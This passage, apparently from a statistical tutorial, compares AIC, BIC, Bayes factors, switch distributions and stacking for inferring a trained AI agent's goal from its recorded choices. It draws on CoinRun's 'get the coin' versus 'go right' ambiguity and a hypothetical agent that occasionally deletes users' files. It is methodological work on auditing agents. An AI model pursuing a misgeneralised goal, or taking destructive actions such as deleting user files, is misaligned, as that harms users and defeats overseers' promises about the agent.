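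### When the more complex hypothesis is true

BIC's protection against spurious motives means that it needs more data to detect real ones. Suppose the agent's true error rates are 7.2 and 10.8 percent, so that the two-door record was typical and H2 is true. With 1,000 choices, BIC misses the pull and selects H1 in about 74 percent of records, compared with 28 percent for AIC. BIC's miss rate falls to about 6 percent with 5,000 choices and about 1 record in 2,000 with 10,000.

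Weaker motives take many more choices to detect. If the true rates are 8.5 and 9.5 percent, AIC has an even chance of selecting H2 after about 6,600 choices, and BIC after about 34,000. With fewer choices than that, an observer who relies on BIC will usually report one motive when the agent has two. The consistency theorem doesn't specify how many choices are enough for a particular agent.

Burnham and Anderson's main practical complaint is that BIC approaches its target from below, so at the sample sizes people actually have, the hypothesis it selects may be far simpler than the target. BIC does best when there are a few large effects and nothing else. The problem is worst when there are many effects of gradually decreasing size, which is the more likely case for a trained network, since it may respond slightly to everything on the screen.

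A true hypothesis can also be too detailed to predict well from limited data. Ding and colleagues generated series of numbers in which each number depended on the previous ten. The true model predicted best when the series had 2,000 or more numbers, but simpler models predicted better with 100 or 500, because there were too few data to estimate ten parameters well. So when an observer has only a short record of an agent's behavior, BIC's choice of a simple goal does not show that the agent's goal is simple.

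### How the prior on a parameter changes the weights

BIC has no explicit prior on the parameters, but Kass and Raftery identify a prior whose results it closely approximates in comparisons like this one. That prior is a normal distribution centered on "no effect", with as much information as a single observation. For the pull λ in the two-door example, its standard deviation is about 3.5. A pull that large multiplies the odds of a mistake by about 1,100 when the coins move from the exit door to the other door. BIC's 19 percent is therefore roughly the answer for someone who considered enormous pulls quite plausible before seeing the data.

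An observer who expects a second motive to be modest could choose a standard deviation of 0.5, at which a typical pull multiplies those odds by 2.7. With equal priors on the two hypotheses, H2 then gets about 59 percent, so the same record, analyzed by the same rule, now favors a second motive. Kass and Raftery suggest halving and doubling the spread of a prior to see how much the result depends on it. Halving it to 0.25 raises H2 to 68 percent and doubling it to 1 lowers H2 to 45 percent, so the 1,000 choices haven't settled whether the agent has a second motive.

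Widening the prior to seem neutral penalizes H2, which falls to 8 percent with a standard deviation of 10 and below 1 percent with 100. Under H2, a wider prior puts more probability on huge pulls that the record contradicts. Statisticians call this Bartlett's paradox. A vague prior does little harm in ordinary estimation, because the data soon outweigh it, but its effect on a comparison of hypotheses doesn't fade as the record grows.

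*Model weights and the foundations of multimodel inference* demonstrates the problem with real data on tagged brown trout in New Zealand. The question was whether a fish's sex or length affected its chance of returning to spawn a year later. The simplest of five models gave every fish the same chance, and the most complex had three more parameters. Under two moderately spread priors, the Bayes factors for the simplest model over the most complex were 390 and 356. Under a very vague prior, the Bayes factor was more than 560,000, although the estimated effects of sex and length hardly changed. BIC gave about 3,700, roughly ten times the values under the moderate priors. BIC was much closer for a comparison involving just one extra parameter, giving 16 where the moderate priors gave 12 and 13.

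If the prior on λ is normal and centered on zero, and the two hypotheses start out equally probable, no choice of standard deviation gives H2 a posterior probability above about 69 percent. This maximum is lower than H2's Akaike weight of 73 percent.

A better prior has to come from knowledge about similar cases. In one of Kass and Raftery's applications, researchers studying a strain of bacteria also had measurements from 12 related strains, which could inform the prior. An observer of AI agents could similarly measure the pull toward coins in other agents from the same training process. If the agents are alike, these measurements would replace a guess about λ with evidence.

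### A strong prior on one goal

The hypotheses themselves need a separate prior, and training history is an obvious source for it. Suppose the agent earned rewards for coins in an earlier stage of training, so the observer gives H2 a prior of 90 percent, or odds of 9 to 1. The Bayes factor from BIC is 0.23, which makes the posterior odds about 2.1 to 1 and the posterior probability of H2 68 percent. An observer who thinks such motives are rare and starts at 5 percent ends up at about 1 percent. If the agent is a program that receives no information about coins, the prior for H2 should be zero, and no record will change it.

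These two observers disagree widely after 1,000 choices, but more data would bring them together if the pull were real. With 10,000 choices and the same error rates, the Bayes factor would favor H2 by about 4 million to 1, enough to make both nearly certain of it. More data helps only if it distinguishes the hypotheses, however. An observer who started out 95 percent confident in "get the coin" would still be 95 percent confident after all of CoinRun's training levels if the rival "go right" used the same choice rule and the same prior on its error rate.

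Reporting the Bayes factor separately lets readers apply their own prior. This is useful when an agent's overseers disagree about what its training was likely to produce.

### AIC as a Bayesian method

Burnham and Anderson justify Akaike weights with a "savvy" prior. For two hypotheses that differ by one parameter, this prior favors the larger by a factor of √n/e, or 11.6 here. Multiplying this by BIC's factor of 0.23 gives odds of 2.7 in favor of H2, or 73 percent, which is exactly the Akaike weight. The difference between BIC's 19 percent and the Akaike weight of 73 percent is therefore equivalent to a difference in the prior.

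Burnham and Anderson add that equal priors are "never innocent" either, because they commit the observer to looking for the truth when a limited record may support only a good approximation.

The drawback of the savvy prior is that it favors extra motives more strongly as the record grows. Under a fixed prior, evidence against a nonexistent motive accumulates because the Bayes factor for that motive shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The savvy prior's odds for the motive grow as √n and cancel that shrinkage, which is why AIC's rate of spurious motives never falls. *Model weights and the foundations of multimodel inference* raises the general worry that data may never overwhelm a prior that changes with sample size. In the trout study, the savvy prior favored the most complex model over the simplest by more than 4,600 to 1. AIC then gave the two similar weights, 30 and 26 percent, whereas equal priors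 and either of the moderate parameter priors gave the simplest model about 90 percent.

The article also disputes Burnham and Anderson's reading of an Akaike weight as the probability that a hypothesis is the best on the list in the KL sense. If AIC measured KL divergence almost perfectly, the hypothesis with the lowest score would certainly be the best, but its weight could still be well below 100 percent. The article concludes that a weight used for averaging predictions must be the probability that a hypothesis is true, given that one on the list is. If that is right, anyone who uses Akaike weights to average predictions about an agent has adopted a prior that makes extra motives more probable the longer the agent is watched.

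## Can one method both predict best and find the true model?

AIC keeps prediction losses small but never stops finding spurious motives, while BIC eventually stops finding them but is slow to detect real motives that are weak. Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved one limit on combining these strengths. In regression, which means predicting a number from other measurements, no consistent selection method (one that eventually picks the true model) can also have the best worst-case rate at which prediction error shrinks as data accumulate.

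### What the theorem rules out

A method's worst-case rate is how fast its prediction loss falls as the sample size n grows, when the true parameter values at each n are those at which the method predicts worst. For models with a fixed number of parameters, the best achievable loss per observation falls as 1/n. *Almost the Best of Three Worlds* (van der Pas and Grünwald, 2014) explains that AIC achieves this rate, while BIC and Bayes factors miss it by a factor of log n.

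Yang (2008), in *Understanding the Literature on Model Selection and Model Combination*, also shows how avoiding false alarms raises the minimum worst-case loss. If the probability qₙ of a false alarm, wrongly selecting the larger of two nested models, shrinks to zero, the method's worst-case loss per observation is at least of order (−log qₙ)/n. BIC's false-alarm rate shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so −log qₙ grows as half of log n. The bound is then of order (log n)/n, and BIC's worst-case loss is about that large. Averaging the models instead of selecting one doesn't avoid the problem, even with Bayesian weights.

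Ding and colleagues, who include Yang, say that a method can be both consistent and efficient, and that consistency conflicts only with the worst-case rate. Efficiency concerns a truth that stays the same as data accumulate, whereas the worst case can be a different truth at each sample size. The theorem is sometimes stated too strongly, as when Aho (2017) cites it for the claim that no method can be both.

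### Why a weak motive is the hard case

Van der Pas and Grünwald give an inequality that shows where the conflict comes from. If the larger model is true, then

expected loss ≤ 2 × (loss from estimating the larger model) + P(miss) × (size of the effect)²

Here P(miss) is the probability of selecting the smaller model. The first term falls as 1/n for any method. The second is small if the effect is strong, because the method rarely misses it, and also if the effect is tiny, because missing it barely worsens prediction. The second term can be large when the effect is big enough to matter for prediction but small enough to miss.

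A consistent method can't avoid this danger, because it has to require stronger evidence for a second motive as the record grows. However long the record is, a real pull toward coins can be just too weak to meet that requirement, and the stricter the requirement, the more the method's predictions suffer from missing that pull.

With 1,000 choices in the two-door example, BIC loses the most from uncertainty about the pull when the pull separates the two error rates by about 4.7 percentage points. Its loss on a new record of the same length is then about 2.0 nats, where a nat is one unit of natural log-likelihood. With a million choices, the worst pull for BIC separates the rates by only 0.19 points, and the loss is about 3.9 nats. AIC's worst loss from the same uncertainty stays at about 0.8 nats.

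A loss of 3.9 nats over a million predictions is negligible for most purposes. So when only one motive is in doubt, BIC's failure to reach the best rate is a weak objection for someone who only wants to predict the agent. The failure matters more when many parameters are in doubt, because the losses add up.

Yang's proof covers linear regression. Van der Pas extended it to many other kinds of data, including yes-or-no choices, for cases in which the smaller model has no fitted parameters. H1 has one, its error rate, so van der Pas's extension doesn't strictly apply to the two doors. Van der Pas and Grünwald suspect, however, that the result holds much more widely.

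### A pull worth 0.001 nats per choice

Suppose the agent really is drawn to coins, with error rates of about 7.7 and 10.3 percent. If the observer knew the best parameter values for each hypothesis, H2 would predict better than H1 by 0.001 nats per choice. After n choices this real advantage contributes 0.001n to H2's gain in log-likelihood. Fitting λ to chance variation adds another 0.5 on average. On the doubled scale used for AIC and BIC,

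expected gain = 0.002n + 1

AIC favors H2 on average once this gain exceeds its penalty of 2:

0.002n + 1 > 2, so n > 500

BIC's penalty is log n, so the condition becomes

0.002n + 1 > log n, so n > about 3,600

At 3,600 choices, the left side is 8.2 and log n is 8.19.

H2 also begins to predict better than H1 at 500 choices. H1 loses 0.001 nats per choice by ignoring the pull, and H2 loses about 1/(2n) by estimating the extra parameter, which is 0.001 when n is 500. On average, then, AIC switches from H1 to H2 when a forecaster should, and BIC switches about 3,100 choices later.

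Individual records vary widely around these averages. At 500 choices, AIC selects H2 in only about 35 percent of records, because a few large gains pull the average up. AIC has an even chance of selecting H2 after about 1,000 choices, and BIC after about 4,200.

### The catch-up phenomenon

BIC's delay is a small example of what van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij call the catch-up phenomenon in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (2008). They demonstrated it on the text of Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, using two crude models that predict one character at a time. The simpler model uses only the previous character, and the richer one uses the previous two. Both start with uniform priors and learn as they go.

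The richer model has many more probabilities to learn, so it predicts worse at first. After about 100,000 characters it becomes the better predictor, but by then its total log-likelihood is about 40,000 bits behind. (Bits are like nats, but with logarithms to base 2.) Bayesian weights depend on the total, so they favor the simpler model by a factor of around 2 to the power of 40,000. The richer model needs another 210,000 characters to catch up. Over those characters, until about character 310,000, Bayesian averaging keeps following the simpler model and loses about 0.19 bits per character relative to the richer one.

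A Bayesian who trusted these priors would have to consider such an outcome practically impossible. Van Erven and colleagues show that, if the data came from the Bayesian average, another predictor would have a probability of at most 2 to the power of −40,000 of beating it by 40,000 bits. Some Bayesians called this "garbage in, garbage out", since nobody thinks that Wilde's novel came from either model, and replied that the remedy is to find better models and priors. Van Erven and colleagues agree that better models are preferable, but answer that people often have to work with wrong ones and should use them as well as they can. That is a fair answer about prediction for an observer whose list of goals is rough, but it doesn't make the leading goal any more likely to be true.

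The delay in the weak-pull example has the same cause. At 500 choices, H2 has just become the better predictor, but under BIC it is still 2.1 nats behind on average.

### The switch distribution

The remedy that van Erven and colleagues propose is to put the prior on sequences of models instead of on single models. One sequence might use the simpler model for the first 100,000 characters and the richer one from then on. The switch distribution averages the predictions of all such sequences, weighted by their prior probabilities and by how well they have predicted so far. For two nested hypotheses, van der Pas and Grünwald use a simplified version in which the only switch is from the smaller to the larger:

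P(D | switch) = Σ π(t) × P₁(choices before t) × P₂(choices from t on, given the earlier ones)

P₁ and P₂ are the Bayesian predictions under H1 and H2, and π(t) is the prior probability of switching at choice t. P₂ is still conditioned on the early choices, but H2's poor predictions of them no longer count against it. The method selects H2 if this sum is larger than the probability of the record under H1 alone.

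A late switch incurs a penalty because its prior probability is low. Van der Pas and Grünwald suggest one prior that allows switches only at powers of two and gives a switch at 2ⁱ probability 1/((i + 1)(i + 2)). For the novel, the penalty for a switch at character 131,072 would be 8.4 bits, which is tiny compared with a deficit of 40,000 bits. In the two-door example, the penalty for a switch at choice 512 would be 4.7 nats, more than the deficit of about 2.1 nats it would remove, so the switch isn't worth making. Switching helps mainly when the richer hypothesis has many parameters to estimate, as a detailed model of an agent's preferences might.

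Van Erven and colleagues prove that selection by the switch distribution is consistent under conditions only slightly stronger than those for Bayes factors. The prior must give positive probability to settling on one model for good. They also prove that the switch distribution's total loss over a record never exceeds that of Bayesian averaging by more than a constant. In the problem of choosing the number of bars in a histogram of data from a smooth distribution, it achieves the best worst-case rate for total loss. Earlier work suggests that Bayesian averaging misses that rate by a factor that grows with the data, although van Erven and colleagues do not formally prove this.

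Van Erven and colleagues suspect, but don't prove, that these results are compatible with Yang's theorem because the two measure loss differently. Yang measures the loss at a single sample size and lets the worst case change with that size. Van Erven and colleagues fix one truth and add up the losses from the first observation to the last. A pull that separates the error rates by 4.7 points is hard to judge around 1,000 choices and obvious by a million, so no single pull causes the largest loss at every sample size. Van Erven and colleagues also expect the switch distribution to miss Yang's rate when the true model is on the list.

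### What the later compromises give up

Van der Pas and Grünwald then worked out how far the switch distribution falls short on Yang's measure. For two nested models of a common kind, its worst-case loss is at most of order (log log n)/n, compared with (log n)/n for Bayes factors. Log log n grows very slowly, from 1.9 at a thousand observations to 2.6 at a million. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, therefore describe the method as combining "almost the best of AIC and BIC".

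An older and simpler criterion, which Hannan and Quinn published in 1979, achieves the same rate. Its penalty is 2c log log n per parameter, where c is any constant above 1. The table compares it with AIC and BIC in the two-door example, with c barely above 1. The false alarms are for an agent indifferent to coins, and the last column is for the pull worth 0.001 nats per choice.

| Criterion | Penalty for the pull | False alarms, 1,000 choices | False alarms, 1 million choices | Favors H2 on average after |
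|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 2 | 15.7% | 15.7% | 500 choices |
| Hannan–Quinn | 2 log log n | 4.9% | 2.2% | 1,500 choices |
| BIC | log n | 0.9% | 0.02% | 3,600 choices |

Hannan and Quinn's criterion detects the weak pull much sooner than BIC, but its false alarms become rarer so slowly that its consistency has little practical value. Its choice of hypothesis can also depend on an arbitrary constant, c. In the original two-door record, H2's gain was 4 points. With c barely above 1, the penalty is 3.9 and the criterion selects H2, but with c = 1.1, the penalty is 4.3 and it selects H1.

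The switch distribution also has an advantage for an observer who checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look interesting. If the observer computes AIC after every choice an indifferent agent makes, AIC will eventually favor a second motive. Van der Pas and Grünwald show that the switch distribution, like the Bayes factor, limits the probability of such a false alarm whatever the stopping rule. The full guarantee requires the smaller hypothesis to have no fitted parameters. H1 has an unknown error rate, so they prove only a much weaker guarantee for it.

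Ding and colleagues describe a different compromise, the Bridge criterion, which is both consistent and efficient. Its penalty for a model with k parameters is

n^(2/3) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k)

and it considers no model larger than the one AIC selects. The first few parameters are very expensive and later ones get cheaper, so the criterion favors a small model unless the data strongly support a large one. In their simulations with 500 observations, its efficiency averaged 0.93 out of a possible 1 when the true model was small, between those of AIC and BIC. When no candidate was exactly right it averaged 0.76, almost the same as AIC and well above BIC.

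The Bridge criterion is less sensitive than BIC to a weak second motive. With 1,000 choices, it adds a penalty of 50 points for a second parameter, compared with 6.9 under BIC. If the second motive improves prediction by 0.001 nats per choice, the Bridge criterion would favor including it only after about 16 million choices. That makes it a poor tool for a short list of goals, whatever its merits for the long series of ever larger models that Ding and colleagues tested.

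Another approach is to use the data to choose between AIC and BIC. *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) proposes an index of whether one of the candidates can reasonably count as the true model. An observer would use BIC if the index is high and AIC if it is low, and this procedure is efficient in both situations. In a version that Ding and colleagues tested, the index averaged 0.93 when the true model was small and 0.13 when no candidate was exactly right. It averaged 0.35 when the true model was on the list but had too many parameters for 500 observations to estimate well. A low index therefore doesn't show that the true goal is missing from the list. Yang's theorem also applies to the procedure, so it cannot both be consistent and have the best worst-case rate.

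### Every guarantee assumes the same source

All of these methods still need future data to resemble the record. Yang measures prediction loss in the same situations that supplied the data. Ding and colleagues define it on new data from the same distribution as the old. Van Erven and colleagues allow each observation to depend on earlier ones, but they stress that their method is meant for a fixed source. A move from H1 to H2 in the switch distribution means that H2 has been fitted to enough data to predict better, not that the agent has changed its goal. Representing a change of goal would take a different model, with a prior that lets the agent switch goals.

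Combining the two aims does not help an observer identify the CoinRun agent's goal from the training levels. "Get the coin" and "go right" still tie there, whether the observer uses the switch distribution or the Bridge criterion.

Even a worst-case guarantee covers the worst agent only in the familiar mix of situations. The loss of 0.001 nats per choice is an average over that mix, so it could be this small even if the pull is strong but rarely acts. Suppose coins appear in only 1 choice in 200, always behind the wrong door, and raise the agent's error rate from 9 to 31.5 percent on those choices. Ignoring the pull would then add an average loss of 0.001 nats per choice on the record. In a building where coins are always behind the wrong door, the added loss would be 0.2 nats per choice, 200 times larger, and none of the theorems limits it.

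## What happens when no goal hypothesis on the list is true?

BIC and Bayes factors can find the true hypothesis only if it is on the list. A list of goal hypotheses for a trained neural network probably doesn't include the true one, because the list contains short descriptions such as "seeks the exit, with a constant error rate". The network may respond to many features of its situation that are not in any of these descriptions.

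### Three relations between the list and the truth

Statisticians distinguish three cases, following a 1994 textbook by Bernardo and Smith. The definitions here come from *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017). In an M-closed problem, where M stands for the list of models, one of the listed models generated the data, but nobody knows which. In an M-complete problem, the analyst has a true model in mind but leaves it off the list because it is too difficult to compute with or explain. In an M-open problem, the true model is not on the list and nobody can write it down.

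The M-closed case fits a scripted agent. If a programmer wrote the two-door agent to seek the exit and err at random 9 percent of the time, H1 is exactly true. H1 is true of a trained network only if the network errs at the same rate whatever the lighting, the color of the doors or its previous choice, and ordinary training doesn't enforce that. Some experiments also suggest that training can leave an agent with several drives. The CoinRun agent's critic and its actions pointed to different goals, and the agents in colored mazes kept traces of their first target. These are toy agents, so they don't show how many context-dependent drives a large network has, but they are a reason not to assume it has exactly one.

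The observer's access to the agent determines which of the other two cases applies. A network's trained parameters determine the probability of every action for any input, so the network is a true model of its own behavior. A developer who has those parameters faces something like an M-complete problem. The true model is available, but it may consist of billions of numbers, so the developer lists goals, which people can understand. The developer can also run the network in new situations and compare its choices with what each goal predicts. An outside observer who has only a record of behavior faces an M-open problem.

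Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, use the term M-open only for problems in which nobody can conceive of a true model. The search for a network's true goal would be M-open in this sense if, as some people suspect, networks have no goals. They argue that outside the M-closed case, the meaning of a prior on a model is unclear because nobody believes the model. They suggest treating the weight as a measure of how much to rely on the model for prediction.

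### Near-certainty about a false goal

Bayesian model averaging combines the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighting each by its posterior probability. Yao and colleagues note that this is appropriate in the M-closed case, where the true hypothesis is on the list. If the true hypothesis is not listed, nearly all the weight goes, as data accumulate, to the listed hypothesis that is closest to the truth in KL divergence.

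Suppose a different agent chooses between two doors, with the exit behind one and coins behind the other. It seeks the exit in bright rooms, which make up 60 percent of the total, and the coins in dark rooms. In both, it takes the wrong door for its current goal 10 percent of the time. The observer hasn't recorded the light and lists only two goals, "exit" and "coins". Earlier, when the exit and the coins were behind the same door, the agent took that door 90 percent of the time, so the observer gives both hypotheses an error rate of 10 percent.

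Both hypotheses are false. The agent takes the exit door in 58 percent of choices overall. Each time it does, the odds in favor of "exit" are multiplied by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and each time it takes the coin door, they are divided by 9. A typical record of 50 choices has 29 exits and 21 coins, so the net effect is to multiply the odds by 9 eight times. If the two goals started out equally probable, the odds in favor of "exit" are now about 43 million to 1, although the agent seeks coins in four rooms out of ten.

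The KL divergence from the agent's real behavior is 0.70 nats per choice for "exit" and 1.05 for "coins". The log odds in favor of "exit" therefore grow by about 0.35 per choice. This growth depends only on the difference between the two divergences, so it would be the same if "exit" fit the agent's behavior well. In fact "exit" fits badly, with an average log score of −1.03 per choice, worse than the −0.69 an observer would get by giving each door a probability of 50 percent. According to the blog post *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, the closest model on a list can be arbitrarily far from the truth.

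The leading goal can also be the less accurate of the two. In about 10 percent of records of 50 choices, the coin door comes out ahead by chance, and the odds then favor "coins" by at least 81 to 1. If half the rooms are bright, the two hypotheses are equally wrong and more data doesn't help. After 1,000 choices, one of them has a posterior probability above 99.9 percent in about 92 percent of records, and chance determines which one. Biologists have met the same problem when comparing evolutionary trees. According to *Introduction. Statistical and computational challenges in molecular phylogenetics and evolution*, a Bayesian analysis of large data sets can assign increasing probability to an incorrect tree when the candidates are almost equally wrong, because its confidence grows faster than its accuracy.

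An observer can look for signs that the list is incomplete. Fitting the error rate of "exit" to the 50 choices gives 42 percent, compared with 10 percent when both goals pointed to the same door. That jump suggests that the errors are not purely random. If the observer then notices the light and adds the hypothesis "exit in bright rooms, coins in dark rooms", it will overtake "exit" after about 20 choices on average, even with a prior of one in a million. Yao and colleagues also prefer to expand the model this way when feasible, and they propose their own method for cases where expanding it takes too much thought or computation.

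### Stacking

That method is stacking, which chooses weights by how well the hypotheses predict together. Earlier versions averaged single-number predictions, and Yao and colleagues extended the idea to whole probability distributions. The observer first computes each hypothesis's leave-one-out probability for every choice. The stacking weights are the values of w that maximize

(1/n) Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Hₖ)

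where yᵢ is choice i, y₋ᵢ is the rest of the record, and the weights are nonnegative and add up to one. The weighted sum is inside the logarithm, so the mixture is scored on each choice separately. A hypothesis that predicts badly overall can keep some weight if it does well on choices that the others get wrong. In Bayesian averaging, each hypothesis's weight depends on its own total score, so a large deficit in that total eliminates it.

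In the example, neither hypothesis has fitted parameters, so leaving a choice out doesn't change their predictions. If w is the weight on "exit", the mixture gives the exit door a probability of 0.9w + 0.1(1 − w). The score is highest when this probability equals the observed share of exits, 58 percent, which happens at w = 0.6. The table compares the results for the typical record. *Bayesian Aggregation* (Yao, 2019) describes the extension used in the last row, which lets the weights differ between contexts.

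| Method | Weight on "exit" | Weight on "coins" | Average log score on new choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian averaging | over 99.99999% | under 0.00001% | −1.03 |
| Stacking | 60% | 40% | −0.68 |
| Stacking by light level | 100% in bright rooms, 0% in dark | 0% in bright rooms, 100% in dark | −0.33 |

Ordinary stacking avoids the Bayesian average's overconfidence, but it barely beats the even split's score of −0.69. No method can do much better without information about the light. Stacking by light level reproduces the agent's real behavior exactly, provided the observer has recorded the light and uses it. Separate weights become unreliable when there are many contexts and few choices in each, so Yao recommends a prior that pulls the weights in different contexts toward each other.

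Yao and colleagues tested ordinary stacking on data simulated from a normal distribution with a mean of 3.4, using eight candidates with means from 1 to 8. Bayesian averaging converged on the candidate with a mean of 3, while stacking kept a mixture and predicted better except in very small samples. They also added copies of the candidate with a mean of 4. The copies shifted Bayesian weight toward 4 and made the Bayesian predictions worse, but barely changed stacking's predictions. Lists of goals can easily contain near-copies, such as "get the coin", "touch the coin" and "reach the yellow disc". If each version gets an equal prior, each one adds to the coin goal's total weight.

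Stacking needs enough data. Yao and colleagues found that leave-one-out scores were unreliable when there were fewer than about five observations per parameter, and that the stacking weights were unstable in small samples.

### Why a stacking weight is not the probability of a goal

Yao shows that if the hypotheses make clearly different predictions, the stacking weight of each is approximately the share of cases in which it predicts best. In the example, "exit" predicts best whenever the agent takes the exit door, which is 58 percent of the time. Its weight of 60 percent is close to that share, and happens to equal the share of bright rooms. The weight will stay near 60 percent however long the record becomes, and it doesn't mean that there is a 60 percent probability that the agent seeks the exit.

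The weight doesn't show that the agent has two drives either. A clumsy agent might always seek the exit but take the wrong door 42 percent of the time when coins are behind it. It would reach the exit just as often, so the stacking weights would again be 60 and 40 percent, even though this agent never seeks coins.

*Rejoinder* (Gronau and Wagenmakers, 2019) gives a more extreme example with 10 successes in 20 trials. Three hypotheses put the success rate below 25 percent, between 25 and 75 percent, and above 75 percent. With a uniform prior on the rate, Bayes' rule gives the middle hypothesis a probability of 99 percent. Stacking gives it zero weight and splits the weight equally between the other two. When one success is left out, 9 successes in 19 trials remain, so the middle hypothesis gives the missing success a probability of about 0.479. It gives a missing failure the same probability.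 An even mixture of the two extreme hypotheses gives every missing result a probability of about 0.498, which is better. Both methods predict the next trial equally well, but the stacking weights would badly mislead anyone who read them as plausibilities. Gronau and Wagenmakers acknowledge that Yao and colleagues recommend stacking only for prediction.

### "The agent never takes the coin"

That example came from a dispute about whether leave-one-out methods can support a simple law. Gronau and Wagenmakers (2018) began the dispute with *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*. They argued that support for a law should keep growing, without limit, as more data agree perfectly with it, and they gave three examples in which leave-one-out weights do not grow this way.

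Their first example fits a law such as "the agent never takes the coin". Suppose the agent has passed within reach of a coin n times and left it every time. The law predicts this with certainty, so its leave-one-out score is zero. The rival hypothesis says that the agent takes the coin at some unknown rate, with every rate from 0 to 100 percent equally probable beforehand. After seeing the other n − 1 choices, the rival gives the missing one a probability of n/(n + 1). Its total score is

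n log [n/(n + 1)]

which approaches −1 as n grows. The rival's disadvantage on each choice shrinks at the same rate as the number of choices increases, so the law never leads by more than 1 nat. Gronau and Wagenmakers turn scores into weights with the same exponential formula that produces Akaike weights, and a lead of 1 nat gives the law at most 73.1 percent. Bayes' rule with equal priors favors the law by n + 1 to 1.

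| Times the agent left the coin | Leave-one-out weight of the law | Posterior probability of the law | Stacking weight of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.2% | 75% | 100% |
| 10 | 72.2% | 91.7% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 73.1% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 73.1% | 99.9999% | 100% |

The limit in this example depends on the rival's prior. Under Jeffreys's prior, a common default that favors extreme rates, the law's weight is 67 percent after one choice and falls toward 62 percent as confirming evidence accumulates. The second example is a law that a success rate is exactly one half, with data split evenly between successes and failures. The third is a law that the mean of a normal distribution is zero, with data whose mean is exactly zero. In these two examples, the law's weight approaches 73.1 percent for any prior on the rival's parameter from the families tested.

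Gronau and Wagenmakers trace the problem to the training data, which help the flexible hypothesis learn its rate but do nothing for the law.

Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2018) replied in *Limitations of “Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection”* that they do not recommend these weights. They prefer stacking, which gives the law in the first example all the weight at any sample size because the law predicts every choice better than its rival. They also objected that the examples assume an M-closed problem, which they consider rare in practice. They see little difference between "the law is true" and "the flexible hypothesis is true and the rate is almost exactly what the law says", since both predict nearly the same data. For prediction, they would usually keep the flexible hypothesis, after checking it carefully, to avoid understating the uncertainty.

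In their rejoinder, Gronau and Wagenmakers asked whether two white swans are enough to show that all swans are white. Stacking would give that law a weight of 100 percent. Vehtari and colleagues had warned that leave-one-out methods treat the record as representative of the future, which is risky when every observation is the same. If exceptions are very rare, the record could easily contain none.

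This is a serious problem for a claim that an agent never does something. Suppose the agent really takes the coin once in 10,000 opportunities. A record of 1,000 opportunities will then contain no exception about 90 percent of the time. In each such record, stacking gives the false law that the agent never takes the coin a weight of 100 percent, and Bayes' rule lowers that only to 99.9 percent. The uniform prior puts just 0.1 percent of the rival's probability on rates below one in 1,000, so the rival gets little credit for allowing rare exceptions. Under that prior, the same 1,000 choices support the weaker claim that the rate is below 0.3 percent, with a probability of 95 percent.

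A third commentary, by Shiffrin and Chandramouli, recommended comparing ranges that don't overlap instead of testing exact laws. According to the rejoinder, they found that this removes leave-one-out's inconsistency. An observer could ask whether the agent takes the coin more or less than 1 percent of the time. With a uniform prior on the rate, if the agent never takes the coin in 1,000 opportunities, the probability that the rate is above 1 percent is about 1 in 23,000. Gronau and Wagenmakers accept such comparisons but also want to test exact laws, some of which they believe are true. For a trained network, a range is usually the better choice, because "less than 1 percent" can be true even if "never" is false.

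### What a single exception does

Navarro, in *Between the devil and the deep blue sea*, criticized the Bayes factor by slightly changing the first example. If one of the n observations is an exception, the law gives the record a probability of zero. The flexible hypothesis gives it a small but positive probability, 1/[n(n + 1)], so the Bayes factor rejects the law with certainty. Yet if there were one exception in a million observations, a working scientist would say that the law is nearly right and that the flexible hypothesis, which assigned equal probability to every rate, was uninformative. Navarro concludes that KL divergence is sometimes a poor proxy for scientific judgment.

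Gronau and Wagenmakers answer that a single exception does refute a law. One even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes would disprove Goldbach's conjecture, however many others obey it. They suspect that anyone who still favors the law after an exception has implicitly replaced it with a third hypothesis, that the law holds "almost always".

Both points apply to AI agents. If a developer has promised that its agent never deletes a user's files, one deletion proves the promise false. But "never" was a poor hypothesis about what the agent pursues from the start, and the observer should have listed "almost never". Suppose the agent deletes a file once in 1,000 opportunities. A prior over the deletion rate that is concentrated near zero, with an average of about 1 in 1,000, makes this record about 250 times as probable as the uniform prior does. Goal hypotheses normally include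 an error rate for the same reason.

### Can Bayes' rule do without a true hypothesis?

Vehtari and colleagues say that Bayesian weights are harder to justify when every listed model is false. Gronau and Wagenmakers reply that Bayes' rule does not require any of them to be true. On their view, a posterior probability compares the listed hypotheses, given background knowledge about which ones deserve consideration. They add that the same objection applies to ordinary parameter estimation. If even the best hypothesis describes the data badly, they would improve the list and compare again.

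This reading of the weights is coherent, but it limits what an observer can report. In the example with bright and dark rooms, the odds favor "exit" over "coins" by 43 million to 1, which is correct given the assumed error rates. But concluding that "the agent almost certainly seeks the exit" also assumes that one of the two hypotheses is true. The odds provide no evidence for that assumption, so the observer would have to check it separately, for instance by testing whether the agent's errors are random.

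Navarro has a broader objection to both stacking and Bayes factors. Statisticians usually test a model on new data from the same process, whereas scientists want theories that also work in new kinds of situation. Lee and Navarro modeled people's similarity judgments for nine items that varied in shape and color. A four-dimensional representation was the simplest adequate account of those judgments. Models built on it did very badly when people had to sort the same items into categories, because it had no separate dimension for a feature such as "circle or not". Those models needed a six-dimensional representation. Navarro doubts that any purely statistical method could have revealed this from the similarity judgments alone.

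In later work on how people generalize from examples, Navarro and coauthors largely set aside numerical measures of fit and instead checked whether their model produced the main qualitative patterns in the data under most parameter values. An observer of an agent could similarly ask whether a goal hypothesis predicts that the agent will change direction when the coin moves, whatever the error rate. If it does and the agent keeps going straight, the hypothesis has failed, and adjusting the error rate cannot fix it.

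## When does good prediction of behavior fail to identify the goal?

A hypothesis can predict an agent's choices well and still be wrong about its goal. A rival goal may predict exactly the same choices, so the record favors neither. Or the observer may have paired the right goal with a wrong assumption about how the agent plans, which can let a wrong goal predict better.

### Equal likelihoods leave the prior unchanged

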